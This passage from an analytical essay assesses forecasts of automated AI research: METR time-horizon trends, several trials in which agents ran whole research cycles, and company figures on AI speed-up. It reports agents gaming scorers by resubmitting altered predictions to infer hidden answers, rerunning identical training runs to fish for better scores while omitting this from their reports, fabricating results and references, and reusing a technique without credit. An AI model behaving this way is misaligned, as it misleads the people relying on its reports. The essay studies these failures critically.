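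*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the gap between benchmarks and real work, using data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It puts the time horizon on this internal work, at 80% success, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. Those estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so the exact ratios are uncertain. OpenAI has separately reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

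Some of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its time horizon would look very short. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect model can't reach 80% overall and has no 80% time horizon.

A constant gap would only delay the dates, by about 21 months, since a factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing, because the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the error in dates taken from METR's trend will increase. A few months of data from one company are not enough to establish a trend, especially if employees gave the models harder work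 as the models improved.

### Few long tasks, and mostly software

The error bars on time horizons are very wide. METR's 95% confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's test set had few tasks long enough to challenge these models. *How to game the METR plot* argues that just 14 tasks dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that because their topics are public, a company could train for them without meaning to.

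METR's main reply is that the growth rate matters more than any single measurement, because time horizons have grown from seconds to days and a twofold error is small by comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Individual time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about five months at the faster rate.

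An error that grows with task length would be more serious. METR had no valid human completion times for 29% of its earlier tasks, so it used experts' estimates, and long tasks were the most likely to need them. If METR's estimates for week-long tasks are double the correct values, while those for two-hour tasks are correct, the newest time horizon would be 20 hours instead of 40, and the doubling time since GPT-5 would be 4.8 months instead of 3.6. Together, these changes would move the date when the time horizon reaches one working year from summer 2028 to summer 2029.

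Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes in 2023, so part of the acceleration in 2024 may have come from models crossing this easy stretch. This can't explain the growth since GPT-5, which was already past the 30-minute mark.

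The tasks are also mostly software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to benchmarks in other fields. Time horizons were growing exponentially there too, but their lengths varied widely. In mathematics they were close to those for software, while on tasks that required operating a computer by sight they were 40 to 100 times shorter. The focus on software is a smaller problem for forecasts about AI R&D, where most of the work is code, than for forecasts about all research.

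### Whether a month-long project is just a long task

The extrapolation also assumes that a month-long project is hard for the same reasons as a day-long one, only more so. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether task length is a coherent enough quantity to extrapolate.

METR's own results give some support to this doubt. If an agent failed at a constant rate for each hour of a task's length, its 80% time horizon would be log₂(1/0.8), or 32%, of its 50% time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would then be almost four hours, but it is about one hour. The model must be failing at some short tasks for reasons other than their length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so what a task required often mattered more than how long it was. OpenAI similarly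 found that a job's price had no relation to the model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though more expensive jobs presumably take longer.

Todd describes the opposite view, which many forecasters hold. They think an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough to finish projects lasting several weeks already has the general skills it needs for projects lasting several months. Time horizons should therefore eventually grow faster than exponentially, because each doubling requires fewer new skills. A reader replied that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can build a major feature alone over several weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan and guide a huge software project, as a senior programmer does.

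The reader's objection is strong for work that involves setting direction. Choosing a good research question may take an experienced scientist an afternoon, so a longer time horizon is little evidence that AI can do it. The results on evaluation design also support the objection, since models that could finish week-long software tasks still produced no evaluation that METR wanted to use.

But some month-long projects may be easier for AI than their length suggests. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Much of AI research can be divided in the same way. Karpathy's agent ran 700 short experiments in two days, and a project made up mainly of such experiments might include no single task longer than a day. AI could then do most of a month-long project well before its time horizon reached a month,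 as long as a person or another agent could divide the work sensibly and interpret the results.

It isn't clear what a time horizon would measure for tasks this long. Most projects that last months involve other people, and a METR author notes that the tasks behind the original trend included no exchanges with a human. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to do a three-year project completely alone, as full automation would require, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

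### What measurement would settle it

In the most useful test, agents would carry out complete research projects that take people about a month, including deciding what to try next. Experts would judge whether they would rely on the results, without knowing whether a person or an AI had done the work. Repeating the test with each generation of models would show whether success on these expert-judged projects grows as fast as success on automatically scored tasks.

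Measuring agents' success rate on month-long projects would be expensive but possible. If agents succeeded at five projects out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be much use. With 20 successes out of 40, it would run from 34% to 66%. Having one person do each of the 40 projects for comparison would take a little over three working years. A METR author estimates that measuring 99% reliability would require about 300 very different tasks at each length. One human attempt at each month-long task would then take about 25 working years.

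To assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks instead of its usual set. One was a contest, which a computer can score, to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. Another tested conceptual reasoning, using arguments that people had rated. Five tasks can't establish a trend, but METR could give the same five to later models.

AI companies could provide better evidence sooner, because they already record how their staff use agents on projects that last for months. The most informative figures would be the share of projects that agents finished without help, how often staff later relied on the results, and how both changed for projects of the same difficulty. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data of this kind. Anthropic let METR examine its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic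 in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the report most of what METR had found most informative.

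## What happened when AI ran whole research cycles

Task lengths are an indirect guide to whether AI can do research. Several teams have tested this more directly by having AI systems take a machine-learning project from idea to written report, then grading the result. The systems almost always finished. In one trial they scored four times as high as two human researchers, but in others the graders rejected every paper.

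### One paper that passed peer review

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with researchers from several universities. The system works in four phases. It first collects research ideas within a subfield that the user names, and discards any that are too close to papers in a literature database. It then writes and runs the experiments. In the version that starts without human code, it tries many variants of a program and branches out from the best ones, first to get something working, then to tune it and run the main experiments. This version ends the experiment phase with ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see which ones matter. In the third phase, the system writes a paper from its notes and plots, and in the fourth, an automated reviewer grades the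 paper.

In 2025, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the top-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw all three.

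The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time. So the result is consistent with a system that writes average workshop papers or considerably worse ones. The team's researchers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

People also picked the most promising outputs at each phase, looking for ideas that suited the workshop and code that ran correctly. Yamada and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a greater total cost. That is true, but someone would have had to pick those papers out, and telling good results from bad ones is part of a research cycle.

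### Papers that look better than the research behind them

An automated reviewer could do this sorting if it were accurate enough. On papers from 2025, The AI Scientist's reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference. Balanced accuracy averages the share of acceptable papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of unacceptable papers that it rejects. But the two made opposite errors. The human reviewers rejected 52% of the acceptable papers and accepted 17% of the unacceptable ones, while the automated reviewer rejected 17% and accepted 52%.

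Such leniency does the most harm when good papers are rare. If ten papers in 100 deserved acceptance, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good, compared with 24% for the human reviewers. An earlier version of the reviewer seems to have been too harsh. In an outside test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), it rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that people had accepted.

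*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. Its system, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent an area of computer science and short guidelines for each stage. The agent chooses the question and does the rest itself. Three agents made three attempts in each of 13 areas, producing 117 papers at about $9 each. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored the papers without access to the code or logs. AI agents then reviewed them again with that access, and two of the researchers inspected every paper by hand.

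| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too small to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments or components missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

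When only the paper was scored, Claude Code's average was between those of human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). But the score barely separates good papers from bad ones, since those averages differ by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers had rated the same accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. When Codex repeated its more demanding projects on faster chips, its average score was slightly lower.

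Codex made up very little, but it also attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its work as a pilot study. An agent can keep its reports accurate by doing modest research, so evaluations need to measure honesty and ambition separately.

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, has much better scores. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave it 107 published machine-learning papers and their code as starting points. For each paper, the system listed the method's limitations, tested ideas for overcoming them on a small part of the benchmark, and ran the better ideas on the full benchmark. It then ran ablations, wrote a paper, and revised it in response to an AI reviewer, running new experiments where the reviewer asked for them. It beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was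 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few large gains raise the average.

AI reviewers also graded the 86 papers. ScholarPeer, which ScientistTwo had used for its revisions, accepted 92%. The Stanford reviewer, which had not been used for the revisions, accepted 72%. That is 62 papers, or 58% of the original 107 problems. Among the human papers that served as starting points, the Stanford reviewer accepted 76% of those from NeurIPS and 97% of those that another conference, ICML, had chosen as spotlights.

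Nam and colleagues also measured how each round of revision affected 49 of the papers. After the second round, ScholarPeer accepted 46 of them, up from 39, while the Stanford reviewer accepted 34, down from 36. The extra round seems to have made the papers better suited to one reviewer without improving the research, though a drop of two could be chance. The Stanford reviewer also accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers in ResearchArena, which is another reason for caution.

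ScientistTwo appears to have solved the problem of made-up results. In an audit of 49 papers, every reported score could be reproduced from the code, and every description of a method matched its program. Eleven of the 49 would have failed the second check without the step in which the system corrects its descriptions. Beating a published method on its own benchmark is also a real achievement, but people had already supplied the problem, a working method and the measure of success.

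Other agents still often report work they haven't done. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own computational studies and to state what a successful paper would have to include. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each of 15 proposals. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the checks for honesty, most often because they reported work that never happened or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is a strict standard, since an agent that met each of 30 conditions 95% of the time would meet all of them about 21% of the time.

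### When people supply a score to raise

Agents did best in Anthropic's weak-to-strong supervision experiment, where they recovered 97% of the gap and two human researchers recovered 23%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum and sending their methods' predictions to a server that returned a score. The models they trained were so small that each run took less than two hours, so an agent could quickly find out whether an idea worked.

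The comparison favored the agents. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If both researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours in total, while the agents worked 800. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test. But the agents' extra time cost only about $22 an hour, and a company would probably care more about the result than about whether the comparison was fair.

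Besides the problem and the scoring rule, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

People also had to catch the agents cheating. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and gave that answer instead of learning from the weak supervisor. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. The team had not predicted these tricks, and disqualified the entries it caught.

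Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap on chat data. The team tested it in only one simple form. The failure is a reason for caution about methods that agents develop on small models, but it doesn't show that the 97% method would fail too.

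Agents have also improved quickly at other tasks scored by a fixed measure. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because it, too, was unusually well suited to automation.

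### When agents have to find the idea

A score is not enough if the agent needs an idea that is hard to find. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can match a recent human discovery that was not in their training data. The first target was SDPO, a training technique from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Usually, a model attempts a problem and learns only from whether it succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message, so the model can learn where the attempt went wrong.

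In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip) but no internet access. They asked each model to develop a new technique that would beat SDPO, a strong existing one. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When compared after similar training times and without the gains from repeated runs, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

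Both models' reports were misleading. When their techniques didn't work, the models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its report at all. A company that received such reports would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time the agents saved.

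Two newer models were probably trained on text about SDPO, but neither matched its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the technique, without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several experiments failed. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it didn't match the original result. These failures suggest that models can't yet reliably carry out difficult ideas, which many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected to be easier to automate than coming up with them.

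Owen and Bye chose SDPO because it worked, so the comparison holds the models to a standard that most research projects don't meet. If 100 human teams had received the same task and 3,000 GPU-hours each, perhaps only a few would have matched SDPO. InnovationEval shows that these models couldn't reproduce one successful discovery, but it didn't test a human team on the same task, so it can't show that they are worse than a typical researcher.

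Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The graders gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1, both clear rejections.

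The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted before the trial that the agents would get stuck on errors. People stepped in to repair a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The agents failed mainly at interpreting their results. They started with hypotheses similar to the authors' initial ones, but rejected them after small, weak tests and reported the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

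The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But some faults, such as exceeding the page limit or concluding from a few failed examples that a whole class of methods fails, don't depend on a grader's preferences. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. One possible reason is that the agents had no score to inflate.

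### Whether AI can choose what to try

These agents gave up on good hypotheses too early, which is a failure of research judgement. In Anthropic's test of next steps, its models' win rate against researchers rose from 51% to 64%, which suggests that this skill is improving. But the test was small, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 60% and 56% to 72%. Some improvement is likely, but it could be slight or large.

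In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, who later led the weak-to-strong experiment, and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on pairs of competing ideas and their results, collected from published papers. On a set of language-processing ideas, the system was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%, which is about chance. The system's accuracy was 77% on the full test, but 64% on ideas that nobody had published. Leading models without the special training did no better than chance. So models can learn this kind of judgement from past results, at least in part. A company with good records of its failed experiments could probably train a better predictor, because published papers leave out most failures.

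Predictions matter because how good an idea looks on paper is a poor guide to how it will turn out. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si's team had 43 researchers each carry out either an AI idea or a human one, spending more than 100 hours per project. Reviewers then graded the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, which came out ahead on several measures. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model that could not test them. An agent that can run a quick experiment should discard many of the bad ones, as the weak-to-strong agents did.

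Anthropic argues that running many cheap experiments might therefore make up for poor research taste. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours and returns a reliable score. The approach would have helped less in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, where the agents had time and money for more experiments but didn't run them.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026) tested whether agents make the same choices as people. Agents made 456 attempts at projects behind 152 papers that ICLR had selected for talks, and often failed to arrive at the original researchers' key decisions. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it may seem, because two good researchers might also approach the same problem differently.

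### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | What people supplied | Who or what graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Workshop theme and choice of outputs | Human reviewers | 1 of 3 papers above the bar |
| ResearchArena | Research area and guidelines | AI reviewers, then people | 0 of 117 papers good enough for a top conference |
| ScientistTwo | Published paper, code and benchmark | AI reviewers | Stanford reviewer accepted papers on 62 of 107 problems |
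| Weak-to-strong | Problem, score and starting directions | A program | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers |
| InnovationEval | Problem, score and starting code | A program, then people | 15% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Research question | Authors of the original papers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| Into the Unknown | Research direction, conditions, code and data | An AI judge using the scientists' conditions | 0 of 135 papers met every condition |

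The agents did better when people had already decided what counted as progress, but that explains only part of the difference. InnovationEval and the weak-to-strong experiment both provided a score, yet their results were far apart. One reason is that the weak-to-strong agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while the agents in InnovationEval had to match a discovery worth publishing. Anthropic's 97% might look less impressive if it had compared its agents with the best method anyone had found after months of work, and Epoch AI's 15% might look better if the comparison were two people working for a week.

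The choice of grader also makes a large difference. The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the original authors later rejected, while the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three AI models score 75 AI-written papers, and one model agreed only weakly with the other two. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

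AI reviewers are more useful for criticizing papers than for judging them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer scored 60% on the quality of its criticisms, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer, and 26% of the problems AI reviewers found were ones no person had raised. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, agents responded to accurate criticism mostly by adding caveats, and the difficulty was working out which of the many problems was fatal.

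The remaining difference is the model. ResearchArena tested models from early 2026, and The AI Scientist's workshop papers are older still. Into the Unknown has the clearest comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the honesty checks on six of 15 papers, GPT-6 Astra passed on 11, and six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its result may be too favourable, but an improvement of this size suggests false reports may become rare fairly soon. There is less sign of progress on the research itself, since no model met all the scientists' conditions on any paper. None of the trials in the table tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models available in late 2026.

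### A trial that would settle it

The best check on METR's trend would be to have experts blindly grade month-long projects by whether they would rely on the results. The same trial could show why these results disagree if it varied only how much of the project people define in advance. The organisers could choose 20 research topics and prepare three versions of each. In the first, a team would receive a question and a way to score the answer. In the second, it would receive only the question, and in the third only the topic, so it would have to choose a question as well. Human teams and agents would start each version at the same time, with the same computing power and a month to work.

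Starting the test before anyone knows the answer would avoid two of InnovationEval's problems, because no model could have memorised the solution and the human results would include ordinary failures as well as successes. A month is long enough to test people fairly, since they need time to get going. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues found that agents built on 2024 models did better than human experts when both had two hours, but that the experts were ahead after eight.

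The graders would need access to the code and logs. The organisers could have one AI model rewrite all the reports in the same style to hide who had done the work. They would also repeat each main result on data and models that neither side had used, since the weak-to-strong methods didn't always transfer. They would have to count every run, including the ones that produced nothing.

The trial should also continue beyond one cycle. Every trial in the table stopped after a paper or a method, so none tested whether agents could use their results to choose a good next question. Each team could use its first result to choose a second project, and its second to choose a third. If an agent drew the wrong conclusion in the first month, it would then waste the next two months building on it, and graders could see the mistake in the later projects.

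For the first cycle alone, 20 topics in three versions would take 60 human projects, or five person-years of work. Testing two AI models would take 120 runs, which would cost $1.2 million if each run used $10,000 of computing. A frontier AI company or a government could afford that. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* already covers 153 runs, some lasting eight days, by 18 models on a single task with a fixed score. With 20 human projects and 40 agent projects in each version, the trial would probably detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 20%, but would usually miss one between 60% and 45%.

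The results would show what still needs to improve. If agents matched people only when they had a score, the main obstacle would be judging results without one. If they fell behind only when they had to choose the question, people could hand over whole projects but would still have to choose the questions. If they kept up in all three versions and over several cycles, full automation of this kind of research would be very close. Frontier-scale training runs would still need a separate test.

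Repeating the trial every six months would help to estimate how long that will take. Suppose agents succeeded on 10% of projects without a score in the first trial and 20% in the second. Their odds of success would have risen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. If the odds kept rising by that factor every six months, agents would reach 50% about ten months after the second trial and 90% a little over two years after it. Two trials are too few to establish a trend, but they would at least measure success at research.

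## Whether AI-assisted research is bringing the date closer

A forecast that extends a past trend assumes that research will keep improving AI at the same rate. This assumption could be wrong in either direction now that AI does part of the research. If AI makes researchers faster, models should improve more quickly than the trend predicts, and full automation should arrive sooner. But past progress also relied on growing staffs and computing power. If AI speeds up the easy work while research still has to wait for scarce chips, long training runs or human reviewers, the forecast date will be too early.

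### What the companies count

OpenAI and Anthropic have released several figures on how much AI contributes to their research. They differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 |
| Employees' estimates of their own output | Anthropic | 4 times what they would produce without AI, March 2026 |
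| Time that agents spend running | OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, August 2026 |
| Work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March |
| Rate at which models' benchmark scores rise | Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate, October 2026 |

Activity figures are the weakest evidence. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figure measures running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends it making a discovery. Output in tokens, the word fragments that models write in, has grown even faster. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in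 November 2025, but this does not mean that OpenAI's research became 50 times as fast.

Lines of code have a similar problem, and Anthropic says its eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work that people would never have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The fixes were useful, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

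Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff avoids this problem because it covered projects they would have worked on anyway. But its accuracy depends on how well they can judge how productive they would be without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. When the company used an earlier staff survey as evidence about risk, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also noted that in its own research it had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

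When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If output is proportional to staff, 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, so agents make the team 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. If output grows only with the square root of staff, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work, agents make the team about 1.3 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but people may find it easier to picture losing colleagues than to put a number on their own productivity.

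The 26% figure comes closest to measuring full automation. Chan and colleagues describe it as the share of R&D work that AI completes autonomously "with only high-level human supervision", which is roughly a 4 on Epoch AI's rating scale. People still choose what the work is for. Two measurements are a poor basis for forecasting from the sharp rise in this share. Extending the rise in a straight line would bring the share to 90% in about September 2027, while extending the growth in the odds would bring it there by January. Neither calculation allows for the last tasks being the hardest.

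OpenAI's November 2026 update shows uneven progress. Of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, agents completed 35% without human help in October, up from 13% in March. They succeeded without help 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running and serving models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents.

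### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, studied Anthropic from the inside from mid-August to late October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

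METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but a ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

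When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison unreliable. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, even if the frontier isn't advancing any faster. The lower figure may therefore be the better guide to when some company will first automate research.

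METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the same share applied to all developers, AI would have made their progress about 1.3 times as fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. That makes AI a more likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out better management or a few good ideas.

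Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its general conclusions and disclose the redactions. But publishing the evidence would not have produced a precise answer. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to put it together.

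Anthropic's estimate was slightly lower. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for a forecast, but it matters more when a company has promised to act at a certain level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

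### Why large gains on tasks become small gains overall

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, and METR's estimates imply that AI made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Both could be right. Amdahl's law, which limited the speed-up to 100 in the example based on Edison's remark, has a general form. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

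overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80% of the work becomes ten times as fast, the total time falls to 28% of what it was (0.2 + 0.08), and the whole process goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the overall speed-up to five times. If AI makes people four times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the rest, the overall speed-up is 1.7 times.

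| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A company that has already made 80% of its work ten times as fast gains little from speeding up those tasks further, and would gain much more from extending AI's help to 95% of the work. Progress on tasks that agents do badly, such as OpenAI's code for serving models, is therefore a better sign of what comes next than progress on tasks they already do well.

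The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which isn't quite true. Once experiments take less effort, a team can run many more of them, so the real limit may be higher than the formula gives. AI can also add work, such as checking the agents' results. If that takes an extra 10% of the original time, the 3.6-fold speed-up falls to 2.6.

### How much sooner automation would come

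Suppose the trend from before the acceleration puts full automation 24 months away. If research now goes twice as fast and continues at that pace, the wait is 12 months. If half of the 24 months consists of things AI can't shorten, such as training runs and safety tests, the wait is 12 months for those and 6 for everything else, or 18 in total. If AI can shorten all of the work but the true speed-up is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, the wait is about 17 months.

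Forecasters can easily count AI's speed-up of research twice. The recent doubling times for task lengths come from a period when AI was already helping with the research. If a forecaster uses them to estimate a wait of 24 months, then halves it because AI has doubled the pace, the forecast will be too early. AI's help shortens the wait further only if that help keeps growing. For example, if the pace of research starts at today's level and doubles smoothly over each year, 24 months of progress at today's pace would take about 15 months.

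The faster progress may also not extend to all the skills needed. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but full automation also requires research judgement. If judgement is improving no faster than before, and it is the last ability needed, doubling the rate of progress on benchmarks will not bring the date forward.

### What could hold research back

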